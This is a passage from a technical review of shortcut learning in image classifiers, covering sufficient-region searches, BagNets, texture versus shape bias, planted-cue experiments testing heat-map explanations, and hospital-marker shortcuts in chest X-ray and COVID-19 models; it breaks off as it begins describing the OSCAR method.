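One likely explanation is how the pixels are arranged. A 10-by-10 crop contains 180 pairs of directly adjacent pixels, so edges and small shapes survive. If we scattered 51 pixels at random over a CIFAR-10 image, we would expect only about five such pairs. The selection criteria also differed, since Ullman's search was for crops that people could recognize, whereas Carter's was for pixels from which a network could classify the image.

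People can also recognize objects from disconnected pieces that preserve the outline. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) replaced the outlines of everyday objects with short line segments or dots and removed some of them. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose among 12 kinds of object. With 35% of the pieces left, they were still right half the time, compared with 8% for guessing. They did better with segments, which show the direction of the outline, than with dots.

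Most of the more than 1,000 networks in the study did barely better than chance on the fragmented outlines, although most could recognise the complete ones. Networks trained on more images did better, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released in 2024, came close to human performance. So many older networks need less of an image than people do when a search picks the pixels, but more when the image is a fragmented outline.

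People can also often name what a fragment shows, such as a beak or the edge of a wing. The Weizmann group suspects that people recognise a minimal fragment in two stages, first getting a possible class from it and then checking that class by working out the parts and how they fit together. A classifier that returns only class probabilities doesn't name any parts. When a person sees a beak in its sufficient region, the network may be responding to something else in the same pixels.

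### Networks limited to small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't combine details from distant parts of an image. These BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50. They process each small square patch separately, give it a score for every class, and average the scores:

score for class c = (1/N) · Σ over patches p of e_c(p)

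Here N is the number of patches and e_c(p) is the evidence for class c in patch p. The patches overlap, and their positions don't affect the total. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore give more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a whole bicycle.

| Network | Patch size in pixels | Patch as a share of the image | Right class among top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 | 0.6% | 80.5% |
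| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 | 2.2% | 87.6% |

The BagNet with smaller patches matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning prominent in 2012. These results show that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using the overall shape of anything larger than a patch. A single patch, 0.6% or 2.2% of a photograph, isn't necessarily enough, because a BagNet adds up the evidence from every patch.

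Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could look up which patches gave the strongest evidence for each class. For flamingos, these were often beaks. For the tench, a large fish, they were often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the photograph. For book jackets, they were pieces of text, which led the network to confuse T-shirts and websites with book jackets.

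A beak and a finger can both fit into a patch of the same size, but the beak is part of the flamingo, while the finger is a shortcut that would fail on a photograph of a tench in a river. A person who knows what a tench is can tell the two cases apart by looking at the patches, but not from their size. Even the beak is not entirely reassuring, since the network also took the beaks of storks and other birds as evidence for "flamingo".

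### Do ordinary networks use the same patches?

Brendel and Bethge found that some ordinary networks of the time behaved much like BagNets. When they scrambled photographs to keep the local textures but destroy the overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, whereas people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize.

They also masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet rated most important, about 13% of each photograph. Masking the squares chosen by BagNet-17 reduced ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.26. Masking those chosen by four common heat-map methods, which had access to ResNet-50, reduced it only to between 0.38 and 0.55. The squares that matter to a BagNet therefore tend to matter to ResNet-50 too, although deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did.

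This resemblance doesn't always hold. Funke and colleagues trained networks to tell closed outlines from open ones, a task that seems to require following the whole line. People were right 88% of the time, a ResNet-50 99.95%, and a BagNet-33 nearly 90%. The BagNet relied largely on detecting the loose end of a short line, which appeared only in pictures with an open outline.

Funke and colleagues then tested both networks on pictures in which short distracting lines obscured this cue. The BagNet failed but the ResNet-50 still did well, so the ResNet-50 had not relied heavily on loose ends. It hadn't learned the human concept of a closed outline either, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour. A fragment that makes sense to people, such as a loose end, may therefore be enough for one network even if another network doesn't use it. High accuracy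 doesn't show that either network uses the fragment as people do.

### Texture and local shape

A small patch can contain a good sample of a texture but only a piece of a large shape. If networks relied mainly on texture, that could explain why small regions are often enough for them. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues popularized the idea that networks rely on texture, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to choose the class of the texture, while people tended to choose the class of the shape.

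In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that this experiment was unfair in three ways. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of shape. They covered the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the image. And people answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second objection, because removing the texture from the background made networks appear to favour shape more, although the shapes hadn't changed.

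Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and tested 20 people and 12 networks. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

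| Viewer | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape (the form of an object's parts) and that better training reduces this dependence. The two ResNet50s have the same design, so the difference between 28% and 62% must come from training. But some of the difference may not reflect better use of shape, because some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble shuffling.

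The comparison between shape and texture is less secure. By the researchers' measures, a smoothing filter like the one in the experiment left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 pieces left only 18% of the shape. Accuracy on the smoothed images might have fallen further if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, which could mislead a network. The results are good evidence against the claim that these networks use little besides texture, but we can't use them to rank the two cues precisely.

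*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the objects in the 2019 pictures are also often unrecognisable. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape's class for only 4% of the pictures on average and the texture's for 21%. The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

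Kim and colleagues made pictures that show either shape or texture clearly. The same kinds of network recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so they can evidently use both. But the shapes and textures belonged to different classes, so the figures don't show which cue determines the networks' answer for an ordinary photograph.

Texture can be a right reason for an answer. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50s on five collections of aerial and satellite images, and smoothing the texture lowered accuracy substantially in all five. Many of the classes in these collections, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by repeating patterns, so a small patch of the pattern may be as good a reason as any in the image.

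## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which cues a network relies on in an ordinary photograph, so researchers have no correct answer to compare a sufficient region with. They can create one by planting a shortcut. They add a coloured square, a line of text or a tint to the training images of one class, then train a network on the altered training set. Since they have every image with and without the cue, they can directly measure how much the network relies on it.

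### Making sure the network relies on the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance with a simple score. For a cue planted in class j,

score = P(answer is j with the cue added | answer was not j without it)

A network counted as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study.

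A cue that predicts the label perfectly in training doesn't guarantee a high score. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier benchmark in which the background always distinguished dogs from birds. The paper's network learned to classify these images accurately from either the animal or the background alone, like the classifier that answers "cow" if either the cow or the tag is visible. The benchmark had counted only the background as a correct explanation.

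Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by making everything except the cue less informative. They kept each image's label with probability r, swapped it for the other class otherwise, and then planted the cue to match the new label. A network that ignores the cue can expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5, the original content carries no information about the label, so a network with 95% accuracy must get nearly all of that accuracy from the cue.

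They also point out that a network can rely on the absence of a cue. If only the positive images have a watermark, the network can classify an image as negative because a corner is empty, and a correct explanation would then highlight that corner.

Researchers who plant a cue also have a copy of each image without it, so they can remove the cue without using a grey patch or a blur. Most natural shortcuts come with no such copy. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained networks to switch to a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appears. To test a heat map, they replaced its highest-ranked pixels with those from the same image without the trigger, and checked whether the network went back to its original answer.

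### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

Dembinsky and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in the same task. They placed Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the network had to name the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the class of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The researchers tested each network on images with the same correlation and on images with random shortcuts, which match the clothing only 10% of the time because there are ten classes. When the training correlation was 95%, a network that used only the shortcut would score 95% on the first set and 10% on the second, while one that used only the clothing would score about the same on both.

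They also tested the two sources of evidence separately. Object-only images showed the item of clothing with the dataset mean everywhere else. Shortcut-only images showed just the square, just the background photograph with the clothing masked, or just the tint on a plain image. The difference between the two accuracies is the foreground preference:

Φ = accuracy on object-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images

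These are tests of sufficiency, except that the researchers chose the regions in advance. A search can try thousands of pixel combinations and may find one that works by accident, but here there were only two candidates. The tests still can't show which cue a network follows when the two point to different classes. A network that can use either cue might score 90% on both kinds of image, which would give a preference of zero. The images with random shortcuts help show which cue it follows, because most of their shortcuts point to the wrong class.

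The main network was a ResNet18 trained from scratch. With the coloured square, it did better on shortcut-only images than on object-only ones at all three strengths, even though the weakest square had matched the clothing only half the time. With backgrounds and tints, it relied mostly on the clothing when the shortcut was weakest and more on the shortcut when it was strongest.

Dembinsky and colleagues then tried four ways of steering the network towards the clothing during training:

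| Addition to training | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Share of the explanation on the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Object-only images with the correct label | Clearest gains, up to 4.8 points on average | Modest gains |
| Images without the clothing, with a penalty for confident answers | Rarely improved | No consistent gain |
| A penalty for explanations that fall outside the clothing | At most 1.6 points on average | Clear gains |
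| A reward for explanations that match the clothing's outline | At most 1.6 points on average | Clear gains |

The increase of up to 14 percentage points in plausibility mentioned earlier came from the two methods that trained the explanations directly. Plausibility rose most for heat maps similar to the one used in training, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel. It rose less for heat maps made by masking parts of the image, which suggests that part of the gain was specific to the kind of explanation the network had learned to produce.

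Training on object-only images worked best against squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, because masking everything except the clothing removes them. It worked less well against tints, which also cover the clothing. It often lowered accuracy on images that still had the original shortcut, as expected if the network had stopped using a helpful cue. A vision transformer gave similar results overall, with less room for improvement.

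The gains are probably overstated, because for each method the researchers reported the training setting that did best on images with random shortcuts. A developer who didn't know about the shortcut couldn't choose a setting that way.

### Why faithfulness could fall as behaviour improved

Some of the networks that relied less on the shortcut had less faithful explanations. With strongly correlated backgrounds, for example, object-only training improved accuracy and foreground preference, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. The score comes from masking pixels in the order of their importance in the heat map, 5% of the image at a time:

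score = Σ over steps i = 1 to n of (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

M_i is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps of masking the most important pixels first, and 0 otherwise. L_i is the same for masking the least important pixels first. The cubed factor gives the early steps the most weight.

Dembinsky and colleagues discuss a network trained with the strongest square and all four additions at once. The network relied more on the clothing, and its heat maps moved onto the clothing too, but the score fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heat maps had changed more than the network's behaviour, so the maps no longer showed how much the network still relied on the square.

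That explanation fits methods that train the heat maps, but object-only training doesn't train them. The formula suggests another reason. Suppose a network uses only a small square and the heat map ranks that square first. The network then loses its answer at the first of 20 steps if the most important pixels are removed first, and at the last step if the least important are removed first. This gives a score of about 5.5, the highest possible.

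A network that recognises a shirt from its collar, sleeves and buttons might keep its answer until the fifth step, which would limit its score to at most 2.3, however accurate the heat map is. The score therefore tends to be higher for a network that depends on one small cue, even if that cue is a shortcut.

Similarly, Dembinsky and colleagues point out that the original heat maps could score well because they highlighted the square. A fall in this score after training is therefore weak evidence that the explanations got worse.

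### Searching for a shortcut without knowing what it is

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would help someone who, unlike Dembinsky and colleagues, didn't know what had been planted. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

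They tested three types of explanation:

- Heat maps, made by four different methods, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered.
- Concept scores measure how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Training-image rankings list the training images that most influenced an answer.

They calculated the heat maps' visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the cue, where 1 means identical. The table gives the range across the four methods.

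| Images | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, clean network | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dog photographs, the ranges for the two cases were almost the same, so a heat map centred on the tag is weak evidence that the network uses it.

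The heat maps largely missed the blur. This result is less certain than it looks from the table, because another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

Concept scores produced fewer false alarms. They also revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them. Training-image rankings had the same limitation, since they brought up other images with tags only if someone first chose an image with a tag.

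Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean network, not told | Clean network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
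|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores tended to reject the faulty network. Among people who hadn't been told about shortcuts, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised doubts. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and people who saw the training-image rankings also gave the clean network a 3.

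### Conspicuous cues and false alarms

Later research supports the concern about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none.

The networks in the first condition learned the shortcut. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a network rates a random dog image as more likely to show a dog than a random cat image. That chance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

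Five heat-map methods gave watermarked pixels about twice the average importance in all three conditions. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance. Among networks trained on images with watermarks, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3%. The importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks. The heat maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

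Clark and colleagues found the same with a cue that covered the whole image. They made half of the animal pictures darker and half of the vehicle pictures lighter. The networks learned to rely on lightness, and their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. But the importance that four of the five methods assigned to lightness mainly reflected how bright the test image was, regardless of what the network had learned.

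Sufficient regions should be less prone to this kind of false alarm. A watermark that the network ignores may have sharp edges, but showing the network only the watermark wouldn't normally produce the answer "dog". A search that uses a heat map to decide which pixels to try first could still include an irrelevant watermark if the region it finds isn't strictly minimal.

Heat maps can also miss a cue when the network has nothing else to rely on. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on bird photographs with random labels and planted a blur, a change in brightness or hue, noise or a watermark. They kept only the networks with an accuracy above 95%. Because the labels were random, these networks had to rely on the planted cue, so nearly all of the importance should have fallen on the altered area. When that area covered 40% of the image, SHAP, the best of five methods, assigned it an average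 of 69% of the importance. A random heat map would have assigned it 40%.

### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. They created ideal heat maps, which highlighted a planted stripe, and heat maps of pure noise. On the measure for known cues, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. The measures also use different units for different types of explanation, so researchers can't use them to tell which type works best.

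Their alternative is to train a second classifier, the detector, to tell from an explanation whether the network being explained relies on a shortcut. The score is the detector's accuracy, and 50% means it found no useful information. For each cue, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it, then trained the detector on 70 of each and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

| Planted cue | Heat maps, flat shapes | Heat maps, 3D shapes | Training images, flat shapes | Training images, 3D shapes |
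|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 100% | 89% | 68% |
| Stripe | 83% | 99.6% | 88% | 87% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 98.7% | 80% | 70% |

On the 3D shapes, the detector could identify the shortcut from the heat maps even when the image didn't contain the cue and belonged to a different class. It was right 98% to 100% of the time in these cases, although people could see nothing unusual in the heat maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information that people can't perceive about shortcuts.

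This weakens the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't provide a way to find such a shortcut. The detector learned from 140 networks, half of which relied on the same cue it later had to detect. Someone with a single suspicious network and no idea what is wrong with it couldn't train such a detector. The images were also very simple, and the accuracies varied a lot between the two datasets.

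Other researchers look for patterns across many explanations, which doesn't require a guess about the cue:

- Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, grouped the sounds that recurred in explanations of audio classifiers. People could then inspect the groups, and this reliably exposed planted shortcuts, such as a classifier that used laughter to predict applause.
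- *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier that produces one overall explanation for each disease. After the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, the text was legible in the explanation for that condition. It was also faintly visible in the explanation for fluid in the lungs, although they had not planted it there.
- Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a method that sorts heat maps into clusters to reveal different strategies. It struggled with complex cues and when very few images lacked the shortcut.

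The last result is discouraging because detection matters most in large collections where the shortcut has no exceptions. The successes mostly involved cues that a person can recognise at once, such as laughter or printed text.

### Planted words and sufficient subsets

The closest evidence on sufficient subsets comes from text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so the articles were the only clue to the label. They trained models with a selector and a predictor, like those described earlier, on these reviews, and the models were more than 97% accurate.

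All but one of the models selected the articles almost perfectly. The other tended to select the first few words of each review, which included some articles. By comparison, a model that used attention weights, a common measure of which words matter, gave only 8.6% of its attention to the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

In a harder version of the task, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label. The articles in the other half were also uniform, but the researchers had chosen them at random. The selectors still picked almost only articles, but some, especially in one of the two model types, missed informative articles and included useless ones. The selected words were sufficient for the answer, but they would mislead a reader about which articles mattered.

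The selectors had to pick a fixed share of the words, so they could include useless ones. A minimal sufficient subset could contain just one informative article, since each one carries the same information. The smallest subset would also be the most revealing, as in Camburu's "bottle" example. This supports Carter and colleagues' view that a tiny sufficient region can expose a fault, at least when the shortcut is small.

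### Local and global shortcuts

The image experiments suggest what a search for sufficient regions would find, but Dembinsky and colleagues did not run such a search, so the predictions below are inferences.

The prediction is best supported for a coloured square. The ResNet18 often chose the matching class when given only the square on a plain background, so the square was sufficient under that mask. On a 32-by-32 image, a search that found a 3-by-3-pixel square would return less than 1% of the image, in an obviously wrong place. The search could instead return the clothing, if that was also sufficient.

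*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) offers some support for the idea that the location of highlighted pixels can reveal a local shortcut. In one experiment, researchers added a coloured patch to a growing share of dog pictures. As the share grew, the network misclassified more ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the most highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. The patch looked the same throughout, so its conspicuousness alone can't explain the increase.

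A tint has no location. Suppose every picture of a shirt has 40 extra units of red at each pixel, and a classifier answers "shirt" if the average excess over the whole image is at least 10. If the fill value is neutral and a share s of the image remains visible, the average excess is

40 · s

Any quarter of the image is therefore a minimal sufficient region. The region could be part of the shirt, part of the wall behind it, or scattered pixels. If the shirt covers a quarter of the image, a search could return exactly the shirt. That would look like a good reason for the answer, even though the classifier uses only the tint and would call a red-tinted shoe a shirt.

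The fraction of the image the classifier needs depends on the strength of the tint. With 80 extra units of red, an eighth of the image would be enough, and with 20 it would take half. Like the location, the fraction doesn't show whether the classifier can recognise a shirt.

Object-only training worked less well against tints, which indirectly supports this argument. The visible pixels in those training images keep their tint, and so do the pixels in a sufficient region on the object.

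The fill value can hide a global shortcut or help reveal it. A heavily blurred copy of the image preserves the tint, so the classifier in the example would predict "shirt" before any original pixels were visible, and the minimal sufficient region would be empty. If the region were large with a neutral fill but empty with a blurred one, that would suggest that the classifier uses something spread across the whole image, such as its colour or general layout. This could be a shortcut, but it could also be a legitimate basis for the prediction, as it can be for a photograph of a beach.

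If a network relies on a blurred background, as in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, filling the hidden pixels with a blurred copy of the image would add the cue. The search might then return very few pixels. With a neutral fill, it might return a piece of the background, but a person looking at that piece would probably suspect the network of relying on the scenery before they suspected the blur.

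Another check is to test random regions of the same size as the one the search returned. If many of them also preserve the answer, the location of the returned region means little. The classifier that uses the tint would fail this check, since any quarter of the image is enough for it. Changing the tint of the full image would be a more direct test, but someone would have to suspect the tint first.

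## Shortcuts found in real datasets and medical models

Natural shortcuts are harder to find than planted ones, because nobody knows in advance what to look for and the test images often contain the same shortcut. Many papers call classifiers that rely on such shortcuts "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to signals unrelated to the sums.

### Source tags on horse photographs

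The best-known case also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

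The researchers then changed only the tag. Removing it from horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but hardly affected the network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

A search for a minimal sufficient region would probably have exposed this shortcut, since the tag is small, legible and far from the horse. But four-fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, and in those the search could have returned a sensible region. The region's location, rather than its size, would have revealed the shortcut, because a distant horse can take up as little of the picture as a tag does.

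The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat the padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and its answers changed markedly when the researchers padded the images differently. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, but they found it with SpRAy, the method of clustering heat maps that Delzer and Bender later found unreliable for complex cues. The border pixels that Carter and colleagues found on ImageNet should be tested in a similar way, by changing only the border.

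Delzer and Bender also point out that when a dataset has very few exceptions to the shortcut, it is hard to tell whether a correction has worked, because the validation images include too few exceptions.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

In medical images, the shortcut is often a sign of where the image was taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two.

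The AUC is the chance that a network scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Even the 0.931 was misleading. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because, in roughly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate it, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from the NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed that a rule based only on the hospital scored 0.861.

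To test whether networks exploit this difference, they created training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two institutions. They varied where the pneumonia cases came from but kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
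| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals, while its results in Indiana tended to get worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but in all four unbalanced cases the gap between the two columns is too large to be chance.

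Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. The network's last convolutional layer divides the image into 49 cells. When they applied the final classification step to each cell separately, an average of 35.7 cells per NIH image were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% probability. The corners were especially informative because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side.

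The fraction needed may therefore fail to reveal such a shortcut. If a pneumonia network raises its score for anything that looks like a Mount Sinai X-ray, and most parts of the image have that look, then many small regions might each be sufficient. One of them could be a piece of lung, which would reassure a doctor. The evidence for this is indirect, because each of the 49 cells draws on a wide area of the image and the network that identified hospitals was not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. Tests on a third group of hospitals, together with the experiment that varied the pneumonia rates, exposed the shortcut.

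Training and testing at a single hospital wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours.

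### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their positive images typically came from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources also separated the classes. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Networks trained on it did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

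The researchers considered other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease in it.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on the markers, because the lungs stayed in view and only the marker changed.

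A sufficient region made up of a side marker would have been an obvious warning, but the patient's position in the frame would have been harder to recognise as a cue. Position differed between the two sources, and moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. A search might return the collarbone, and a reader could easily conclude that the network was using the bone itself rather than its height in the image.

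DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network at new hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. The difference in patient position appeared in both their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in either dataset, so if more men than women tested positive everywhere, a network could rely on sex and still do well at new hospitals. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

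Some shortcuts in these datasets have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut and then try to separate COVID-19 images from the rest. They showed that the two classes in COVIDx, an early public collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. Three collections assembled by medical professionals showed no such differences. This test shows that the data contain the shortcut, but not that a particular diagnostic network uses it.

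### Tests with the object removed

Researchers can also remove the object and check whether the classifier still works. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that classified skin images without the lesion, eye photographs without the optic disc, and COVID-19 X-rays without the lungs. In the eye and X-ray studies, networks still performed well or could still distinguish healthy patients from ill ones. The skin and eye studies did not test whether clinicians could also diagnose the altered images.

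Sourget and colleagues used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection from a hospital in Spain, to train separate networks on full images, images without the lungs, and images with only the lungs. They cut out the lungs either along their outline or as a rectangle that also included most of the area between them. For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, every network had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 when tested on images masked in the same way as its training images. For pneumonia, networks trained on images with the whole rectangle removed still reached at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60.

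A radiology resident with five years of experience then looked at a sample of the images. In those without lungs, he identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible when only the lungs were missing.

For all five conditions, the networks trained on full images did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs. The good results without the lungs are the stronger evidence, because a network that has never seen a masked image is more likely to do worse on one than better. That unfamiliarity could explain the poor results with only the lungs, but so could missing medical evidence, since an enlarged heart and some effusion lie outside the lung outline. Performance rose considerably when the visible area grew from the outline to the rectangle.

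Mask leakage could also explain the results of networks trained on masked images. The mask's outline shows the shape of the lungs even when their contents are removed, so the researchers also used rectangular masks. However, a rectangle still reveals the size of the lungs.

Restricting a network to the lungs doesn't clearly improve it either. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), a ResNet50 trained on original X-rays had the highest average AUC, 0.794, ahead of networks trained on images with the area around the lungs masked. The masks could have removed useful medical context, useful shortcuts or both.

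Sourget and colleagues got a seemingly reassuring result with eye photographs. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup inside it. On Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs, networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78. The AUC was 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 when a rectangle around it was missing. Judged by location, these networks were using the right part of the image.

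The researchers then enlarged the visible area slightly in the glaucoma images only, and the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks seemed to treat a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone isn't one. A sufficient region that covered exactly the disc would not have revealed this. But the disc-only networks' training images were masked along the disc's outline, which made its size unusually conspicuous, so networks trained on full photographs may rely on it less.

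### Shortcuts that seem to cover the whole image

A cue like a patient's sex could affect much of an X-ray without being visible to a radiologist as a distinct object. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present a method called OSCAR for finding where such a cue is. For chest X-rays, it works as follows:

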